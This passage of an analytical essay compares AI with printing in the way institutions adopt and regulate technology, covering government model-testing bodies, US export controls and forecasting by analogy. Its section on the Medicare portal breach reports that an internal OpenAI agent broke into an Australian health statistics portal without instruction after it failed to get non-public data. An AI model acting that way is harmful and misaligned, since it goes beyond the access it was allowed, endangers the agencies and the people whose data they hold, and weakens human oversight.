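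Among Catholics, the Father Justin case fits the prediction best, since the objections concentrated on an act reserved for priests and the chatbot remained available as a source of information. Leo's advice on homilies fits less well, because it restricts clergy but doesn't stop lay people from asking a chatbot about the Gospel. He argued that a preacher shares his faith in a homily, and that a machine has no faith to share. A sceptic could reply that priests need to offer something a machine cannot to keep their congregations. Either motive would lead to the same advice, so the advice alone doesn't show which mattered more.

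The other drivers explain much of what authority does not. Expected gain probably accounts for most private use, because a chatbot can draft in seconds a sermon or legal argument that would take a person hours. Competition affects lawyers more than judges, since a firm that refuses AI may lose clients to a cheaper one, while courts do not compete for cases. Brinsa's example suggests that training and a written policy are not enough if nobody checks the cited decisions.

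The difficulty of enforcement best explains the form of English court rules on AI. Nobody can reliably tell from a polished document whether AI helped to write it, so a ban would mostly restrain honest lawyers. It is much easier to hold the person who submits a document responsible for its accuracy, because the court has to investigate only when something looks wrong. This works less well for litigants in person, who often cannot tell a real precedent from an invented one and have no professional licence to lose.

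Lawyers now have two reasons to object to chatbots that give the public legal advice: concern for accuracy and protection of their profession. Better models may help to distinguish these motives. If chatbots' advice became at least as accurate as an ordinary lawyer's and professional bodies still tried to restrict it, concern about errors would no longer be a convincing explanation.

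## How governments evaluate and regulate advanced AI

Courts can deal with most AI errors after someone notices them. But governments worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons want to find dangers before a company releases a model, so several have set up bodies to test frontier models. A government can have the expertise to test models and check companies' claims without the legal power to act on the results, or the reverse.

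### Four approaches to testing

The UK founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting skilled people despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, and several use the institute's free testing software.

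The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do so. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can also call on experts from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, so that figure understates what the United States can do.

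The European Union's AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but their work includes supporting the AI industry and writing guidance as well as assessing models. That year the office invited bids for a contract worth about €9 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, which suggests that it could not do all the assessments itself.

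The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing research bodies that represents China in international discussions. A separate regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires companies to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of this is closer to the licensing of books than to British tests for dangerous abilities. Chinese researchers also test for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and deception.

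| | Staff and money | Access to models | Examples of published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year (2025) | Voluntary, often before release | Tests of individual models; reports on trends |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | Voluntary, often before release | Joint tests with the UK; tests of Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff across all its work (2025) | Can demand access to models on the EU market | A code of practice under which developers report risks |
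| Chinese bodies | No combined figure | Companies must assess and register public chatbots before launch | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |

The figures come from different years and cover different kinds of work, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the four. Published tests are an imperfect guide to a body's skill, because it may keep its most worrying results secret. Some bodies also have a commercial role. CAISI was part of a department that promotes American exports when it reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones.

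New Zealand's AI strategy of July 2025 favoured a light-touch approach based on existing laws and did not create a testing body. Without one, a government can read developers' safety reports and whatever foreign institutes publish, but it can't easily investigate questions that nobody else has studied, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Māori. Going without a testing body saves money and may be sensible for a country of about five million people, as long as other governments keep testing models and sharing the results.

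### What voluntary access is worth

The UK institute lost access to new American models in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold them from the institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, during which the institute's staff, budget and expertise had not changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

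*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's oversight of advanced AI. They include the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require companies to report incidents or stop a release. If the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer does not have to act. The committee wants a combination of measures, including an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

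The committee also acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of doing business in the UK, but a company might delay its launch there, and a hostile US administration could object.

One argument for keeping testers and enforcers separate is that a company may show less to a body that can punish it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements and offers to help developers agree on good practice. The committee's proposals could keep the two roles separate by giving enforcement to another body.

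### The American framework and the June export controls

Most of the leading AI developers fall under United States jurisdiction. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Its two main schemes were a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities and a framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order described both as voluntary. The order expressly avoided creating a licensing system, which the president could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

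The government went further on 12 June. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what Americans may supply to foreigners, to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a few organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

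Critics objected to the method as much as to the result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government acted against Anthropic without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. The action apparently began with Amazon's report that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were acting on a safety concern or punishing the company. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw it as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system.

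If Transformer's account is right, the government had a testing body and the legal means to act, but did not use them together. CAISI could have set thresholds in advance and measured the models against them. Officials instead relied on a law written for other purposes, much as American platforms once handled deepfakes through copyright complaints.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner reaches a similar view. A developer that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best models has good reason to accept an invitation to cooperate. In October Conner still could not find out which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies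 from sharing models with other governments, which was a practical question for the British testers.

Secrecy also makes the framework's technical quality hard to judge. A review could be required when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. This threshold is attractive, according to Tech Policy Press, because officials can measure computing power and know it before training starts. But a developer can stay just under the threshold, or later add abilities through further training that takes little computing power. The article therefore recommends using computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

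The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that a scheme built on cooperation with developers was never likely to cover Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Early modern rulers had the same difficulty with printers across the border, although a copy of a model can arrive in minutes.

### European law and missing authorities

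The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives officials the powers that the British committee wants. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, get access to them for evaluation, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most other enforcement falls to the 27 member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible. Most missed the deadline. Denmark met it with a law passed that May, which made the national court administration responsible for supervising the courts' own use of AI. Italy's parliament passed its law in September. Germany's cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026, six months after the deadline. Germany had held an election in February 2025 and spent part of that spring forming a government, and it also had to divide responsibilities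 between federal and state authorities. A lack of resources does not explain why Germany acted later than Denmark, since it has far more money and officials.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps to choose employees or decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and similar rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Another was weaker enthusiasm for the law, as industry and several governments had lobbied for a delay.

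### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

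Emails later tabled in parliament show how the news travelled. The table follows the account in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
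| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, which may excuse some of the first 54 days. But it then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

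The government was responsible for the last nine days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that procedures for handling cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a case like this one. Staff correctly treated the email as a report of a software flaw, but did not at first consider the implications of a company's agent finding and using the flaw on its own.

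Services Australia has also been slow to report data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that it notified the privacy regulator of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and took at least 50 days to report 117 of them. Those cases did not involve AI, but they suggest that a new legal duty to report quickly will not work by itself, since public agencies have been slow under an existing one.

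Australian officials could check only part of what OpenAI told them. They could inspect their own server and test the vulnerability, but OpenAI held the records of what the agent had tried, why it had changed targets and whether other agents had done the same elsewhere. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepts that developers know most about their models' behaviour. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with fixed deadlines and arrange staff exchanges with AI companies. A parliamentary committee proposed placing independent experts inside the companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

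### Weaknesses in cryptography

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping messages secret and letting computers confirm who sent them. In a joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

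The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Americans informed the British government, and Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery through classified channels. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he confirmed that it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, but referred questions about its origin to the NSA.

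Few people outside the two companies could examine the mathematics. The NSA has its own cryptographers and had been told directly. Britain has skilled cryptographers too, though Whitehouse did not describe how his agency had reached its judgement. Governments outside these intelligence partnerships and university researchers had to decide how to respond without knowing which algorithms were weak. The companies had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing the method would help attackers. Anthropic was more open that same week about a separate result, its work on a possible future attack on some post-quantum methods. It showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published it.

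Australia, like Britain, shares intelligence closely with the United States, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox. Sharing intelligence helps only once one of the governments has the information. The breach was also harder for a company to notice than the cryptographic finding, because it was buried among billions of runs, whereas the researchers testing the model's cryptographic ability were looking for exactly what they found. The two cases therefore don't prove that companies inform their home government faster than other governments, although the home government has more ways to reward or punish them.

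### What audits show about governments' own use

After a government learns of a danger, it still has to change its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move theirs to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. American agencies have deadlines between 2030 and 2035 under an order signed in June 2026, and Britain has kept its target of the end of 2030 for its most important systems. The government dates are several years later than the companies', though the comparison is a little unfair because governments have more old equipment to replace.

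Audits reveal more than national rankings about how well departments have adapted to AI, because auditors can demand internal records. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies for a report in March 2024. It found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and that 70 per cent considered a lack of skills an obstacle.

The US Government Accountability Office found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies grew from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. That is rapid uptake, but a single reported use can be anything from a small experiment to a system used by thousands of staff. Some of the growth may also come from better record-keeping.

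In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found that the Australian Taxation Office had only partly effective arrangements for governing AI. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024 and had not completed the required data ethics assessments for about three-quarters of them. Such an office would probably earn points on a readiness score for both its models and its ethics policy. The audit office is now examining whether the health department is ready to use AI to detect improper Medicare claims, according to RACGP, the college that represents Australian family doctors.

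These audits covered different questions in different years, so we can't use them to judge which government adapts best. They all found that departments started using AI before they had the staff or procedures to manage it.

Official advice also dates quickly. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that in May 2026 Australia's Department of Home Affairs told agencies to fix basic security first, and that they did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves. The advice about basics was sound, because ordinary security work aims to remove flaws like the one in the Medicare portal, which let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. But by November ministers wanted agencies to use AI to find such flaws before anyone else did, and PM&C recommends greater use of AI in cyber defence.

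### Is light regulation a choice?

Many governments with few AI rules do not see this as a failure. The James Madison Institute argues that voluntary testing already gives officials time to find threats without new laws, and that any power to block a release will eventually become a political weapon. The June action against Anthropic lends some support to that fear, but it also weakens the argument against new laws, because the government needed no new licensing law to take it. Published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials better than the absence of a statute did.

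Australia is the best evidence that light regulation can be a choice. In April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that it would keep building on existing laws. Seven months later, after OpenAI's Medicare breach became public, ministers announced a dedicated regulator, compulsory safety and security rules, and large penalties for companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Australia did not acquire many new experts between April and November, but ministers changed their view of the risk and of how much political trouble another breach would cause.

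However, announcing a regulator is much easier than staffing one. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. A government may also choose light rules partly because it knows it could not enforce strict ones. It is then hard to tell how far the rules reflect the government's preference and how far its lack of capacity, especially since ministers are unlikely to admit the latter.

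Money seems to matter least among the countries discussed here, because all of them can afford a testing body. Britain has spent heavily on testing and still has no law that guarantees access. Skilled staff matter more, because without them officials can only record a company's account, not question it. Very few governments, for example, employ people who could have understood the discovery in the cryptography case.

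British testers cannot act on everything they learn because their legal powers are limited. Legal powers explain less in Europe, where the law came first and many of the authorities were set up late, and in the United States, where officials found a way to act without a law made for the purpose. Political will is visible mainly after something has gone wrong, when it is hard to distinguish from a government's reaction to a threat to its own authority. The Medicare breach, for example, did little direct damage, but it happened on a government system and the government was among the last to know.

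Officials who work closely with AI developers get models early, learn what to look for and hear about problems sooner. Australia's reviewers want AI companies to open research and safety offices in the country, partly to give the government more influence over them. But a government that depends on a company for information, jobs and access may hesitate to punish it. Governments in the Low Countries and England faced a similar problem when they relied on printers to police the book trade. Their problem was milder because printers had rivals in every large town, whereas only a handful of companies can build a frontier model.

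## What the historical cases predict about AI, and how far to trust them

The five drivers can guide expectations about AI only if they lead to predictions that could prove wrong. The table gives one such prediction for each driver, which researchers could check at the end of 2030. Most compare two similar groups, because a delay on its own could have several causes.

| Driver | Prediction | Indicator to watch | Result that would count against it |
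|---|---|---|---|
| Authority at stake | Lawyers' professional bodies restrict AI advice to the public more tightly than lawyers' own use of AI, even where both are equally accurate | The rules for each use, alongside error rates | The two sets of rules converge as error rates fall |
| Expected gain | Offices with huge numbers of similar cases use AI most, and offices with few cases use it little even without a ban | Share of cases that staff handle with AI, by size of caseload | Caseload makes no difference among offices that are free to use AI |
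| Skills and organisation | Offices that reorganise their work gain much more from a model than offices that only give staff access to it | Processing times and errors before and after adoption | Both kinds of office gain about the same |
| Competition | Private arbitrators, who compete for cases, adopt AI sooner than courts that hear similar disputes | Date and extent of use in each | Courts adopt it as early and use it as much |
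| Cost of control | Limits on models that people can run on their own computers go unenforced, while limits on the largest developers last | Enforcement actions of each kind | Limits on private use hold for years |

The comparisons are imperfect. Arbitrators differ from courts in the authority they have to protect as well as in having rivals, because the parties to a dispute choose and pay them. Some of the predictions are also easier than they look, because evidence from the first four years of chatbots already supports them. For example, the Australian tax office was using 43 AI models in 2024, so only new evidence could fairly test the claim about caseloads.

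### Will institutions grow further apart?

Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make institutions in different countries less alike. They borrow the idea of a critical juncture, a shock that turns small differences between institutions into large ones, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. Their example is the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce and wages rose. In Western Europe workers gained bargaining power and feudalism weakened, but lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger.

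Nagar and Eaves give four reasons why AI could have a similar effect. AI affects many kinds of work in different ways, so countries will adapt different institutions first. It changes faster than laws, so old legal differences will shape how people use it. Access is very uneven. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not online. Governments also disagree about what AI will do. The United Arab Emirates sees it as a way to industrialise, Britain set up its testing institute out of concern about serious harm, and other governments expect mainly disruption to jobs.

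Judging by the historical cases, institutions will diverge more the faster AI's capabilities grow and the more concentrated they become. If progress is fast and concentrated, the United States and probably China will build agencies to regulate trade between AI agents while some other countries are still extending internet access. If AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, governments will have time to learn from one another, and their responses will differ less.

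This rule combines two causes that may not occur together. In Nagar and Eaves's own example, the plague struck both halves of Europe, so the divergence did not depend on a few countries having something that others lacked. AI could likewise improve quickly while also spreading quickly through open models that anyone can download. Countries would then differ more in how much they used AI than in when they got it, judging by the adoption records for earlier technologies.

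A fair test would therefore measure how much institutions use AI, such as the share of benefit claims that officials in rich and poor countries process with it. If the gap between those shares narrowed while AI kept improving rapidly and a few countries still controlled most of it, there would be good reason to doubt the rule.

### Do organisations or models set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly than models do, and that this will determine how fast society changes. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should start there, by asking what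 stops computer simulations from doing more of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures.

Two of the three made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. Factory electrification is good historical support for their view, because the motors worked in the 1880s but most of the productivity gain came after 1919.

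The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much faster change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases this in large part on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

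There are signs that this has begun. Patel cites the research group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

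Kapoor and colleagues answer this kind of argument by pointing to a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that narrow progress in AI research becomes general progress because better training methods improve models at many tasks at once. GPT-6 can't edit his videos, yet it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated AI researchers to make a similar advance in a single year. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

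The two forecasts partly concern different things. Patel predicts what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues predict how soon society will change as a result. A model could match the best lawyers in 2030 while American courts are still waiting for a rule on AI evidence. The important question for institutions is whether very capable AI would shorten such waits. Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who expect superintelligence to transform society quickly tend to assume it would, without examining the obstacles.

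Anthropic's figures are some evidence that an organisation can change how it works within months, but an AI developer is close to the easiest possible case. Its staff build the technology and need few outsiders' permission to use it in their own research. A court would have to satisfy litigants, appeal judges and often a legislature before making a similar change.

Forecasters who take rapid progress seriously also disagree about dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. An institution that plans only for slow progress is therefore ignoring an outcome that even Erdil gives about a one-in-five chance.

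### Where the comparison with printing fails

In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue that people who compare AI with printing often don't specify which property of the press matters. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. They argue that the split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers, as well as the press. So the fact that AI changes access to texts is not enough reason to expect it to split churches or courts.

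The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Qadri and colleagues say the structural consequence of printing was identical copies, free of the errors of hand copying. Adrian Johns would dispute even that, because printers and readers had to work to make printed texts reliable. Five differences between AI and printing affect the predictions more directly.

**Speed of improvement.** European printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, so a court or church had to learn only once what a press could do. AI models improve within months, so institutions have to keep evaluating them. This favours institutions with permanent expert staff and should widen the differences that Nagar and Eaves expect. A late start may do less harm, however, because a court that waits two years can begin with a better model. The technology publisher O'Reilly argues that knowing how to redesign work becomes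 more valuable as models change faster, because it is the only asset that stays useful with each new generation of models. If that is right, rapid improvement makes the prediction about skills more likely to hold.

**Individuals can adopt AI before their institutions do.** A fifteenth-century press cost years of a craftsman's wages, and officials could usually find out who owned one, but a clerk can open a chatbot on a phone. Employees will therefore probably start using AI earlier than the printing cases suggest, and more of that use will come before any rules exist. Bans will also be harder to enforce. But institutions may learn little from this early use. O'Reilly cites the business professor Ethan Mollick's observation that employees hide their use of AI when sharing a method could make them look replaceable.

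By 1500, 205 European cities had had a press, whereas only a handful of companies make frontier models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Having so few suppliers makes AI easier to control than printing was for early modern rulers, but mainly for governments that have the companies on their territory. This would tend to lead to tighter limits on developers and larger differences between governments. Open models have the opposite effect, so the prediction about how hard AI is to control depends heavily on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

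A press printed only what someone had set in type, but an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal without anyone telling it to. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of reasoning, while AI agents can replace the reasoning. Readers had to interpret a printed Bible or statute themselves, whereas a chatbot offers them an interpretation. Institutions whose authority rests on interpretation therefore have more to lose from AI than from print, and we should expect them to resist it more strongly. The article also warns that people had similar fears about printing and the telephone, so alarm alone is poor evidence that AI is different.

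AI may also be harder to trust than a printed book. English judges around 1600 relied on printed reports partly because they knew who had written them. Qadri and colleagues point out that a language model blends its sources before it produces an answer, and they argue that adding citations afterwards does not restore the link between the answer and its sources. They think a system that retrieves documents before it answers keeps more of that link but still rewrites what it found. Courts may therefore use AI for a long time before they rely on its output as authority. Tests of accuracy could give courts some of the assurance that an author's name once did, as the draft American rule on AI evidence would allow.

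AI can help institutions adapt to it, whereas electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. It can already write software and draft procedures, and it may be able to help replace old systems such as the Internal Revenue Service's master file. This should shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled staff, but it will help less where a bishop, a trade union or a parliament refuses to agree. If AI takes over much of the technical work of adaptation, skills will explain less of the difference between institutions and authority will explain more, which is the reverse of what the electrification of factories suggests.

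### How well have analogies predicted technology?

*The Information Age and the Printing Press* (Dewar, 1998) used the history of printing to predict the effects of networked computers. Dewar, a researcher at the American institute RAND, expected about 50 per cent of US households to have a computer and 30 per cent to be online by 2010. He called these estimates very conservative, and the US census figures for 2010 were much higher, at about 77 and 71 per cent.

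But those numbers came from trends in computing, not from the history of printing. He drew vaguer predictions from the comparison itself, expecting profound, mostly unintended changes that would take decades to see clearly. These predictions fit what has happened so far, though it is hard to say what would have proved them wrong. A firmer claim, that copyright would not work on networked computers, looks wrong, since publishers and film studios still enforce it online.

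Dewar also advised governments to leave the internet unregulated, arguing that societies that regulated printing fared worse than those that did not. The European record is more mixed. England licensed the press for most of the period up to 1695, and the authorities in the Low Countries examined books before publication, yet both had thriving book trades. Dewar also warned against concluding that the internet would develop as printing had.

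A single forecast can't show how reliable forecasting by analogy is. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a standoff over a dam, and asked them to choose the likely outcome of each from a list. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar cases, rated how similar each was and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast.

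Unaided experts were right 32 per cent of the time and experts using the structured method 46 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random guessing. The structured method's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the dam to 8 per cent for a company takeover. Because the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, some of the difference may come from who took part. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), reports 60 per cent accuracy among experts who thought of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Nobody can meet that second condition when the closest case is fifteenth-century printing.

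Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, tested analogies between technologies. They used a standard formula for the spread of new products, the Bass model:

new buyers = (*p* + *q* · *Y*/*m*) · (*m* − *Y*)

Here *m* is the number of people who will eventually buy the product and *Y* is the number who already have. The value of *p* reflects how readily people buy regardless of what others do, and *q* reflects how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. With *m* at 100, *p* at 0.02 and *q* at 0.4, a product with 20 buyers gains 8 more in the next period. Before a launch, a forecaster has no sales data to estimate *p* and *q*, and so borrows their values from an older product.

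Goodwin and colleagues used 23 consumer electronics products, such as fax machines and video recorders, to forecast US sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. All the methods they tried tended to produce large errors. Averaging several older products worked better than relying on the most similar one, though using more than five or six helped little.

Neither study covers institutions' responses to a technology, which take longer and are harder to measure than sales or the outcome of a dispute. Still, both suggest that a forecaster should compare AI with several technologies, not just printing. The telegraph, the telephone, public clocks and punched-card machines all affected institutions, but few people cite them in debates about AI.

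### How much several cases add

Extra cases help only if they are independent evidence. Suppose someone gives even odds to the hypothesis that authorities restrict technologies that threaten them. By Bayes' rule, a case that is twice as likely to occur if the hypothesis is true as if it is false doubles the odds to 2:1, a probability of 67 per cent. Three independent cases of the same strength double the odds three times, to 8:1, or 89 per cent.

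| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 1:1 | 50% |
| One case | 2:1 | 67% |
| Three independent cases | 8:1 | 89% |
| One story told three times | 2:1 | 67% |
| Three overlapping cases (the second and third multiply the odds by 1.2 each) | 2.88:1 | 74% |

The fourth row applies to the supposed Ottoman bans on printing, because ten modern books that repeat the story are no stronger evidence than André Thevet's account, the earliest known source. Dewar's forecast has a milder form of the same problem. He cites the Reformation, the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution as effects of printing, but relies heavily on Elizabeth Eisenstein for each, so an error in her general argument could weaken all three claims.

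These probabilities concern past technologies, and the hypothesis may not carry over to AI. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it does, and that otherwise the historical cases are uninformative and the odds stay even. The 89 per cent then falls to 0.7 × 89 + 0.3 × 50, or about 77 per cent, and the 67 per cent falls to about 62. Someone who has really heard only one story should not be much more confident about AI than before.

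### Famous cases and hindsight

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the cases because they fit. Suppose a technology that threatens an authority is restricted 60 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30 per cent if it is false. A randomly picked case that shows restrictions doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true. But if a writer looks through five independent cases and reports one that fits, the reader learns only that at least one of the five did. The chance of that is 99 per cent if the hypothesis is true and 83 per cent if it is false, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.19. A starting probability of 50 per cent would rise to 54 per cent.

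Writers do seem to search this way. In *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, Graham (2016) observes that people constantly look for an image of themselves in the past. Green and Armstrong suspect that forecasters often stop at the first comparison that supports their view. They describe how American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing it with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

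Hindsight affects which cases we choose, even when we choose honestly. We compare AI with printing and electricity because we know how important they became. Dewar recalls that forecasters badly underestimated the use of computers and overestimated that of airships, but people seldom compare AI with airships. Historians also tend to study the Ottoman delay in adopting printing as a mistake that needs explaining, because they know what printing later did in Europe. A fairer sample would include inventions that institutions ignored without loss, but those left fewer records because people had little reason to write about them.
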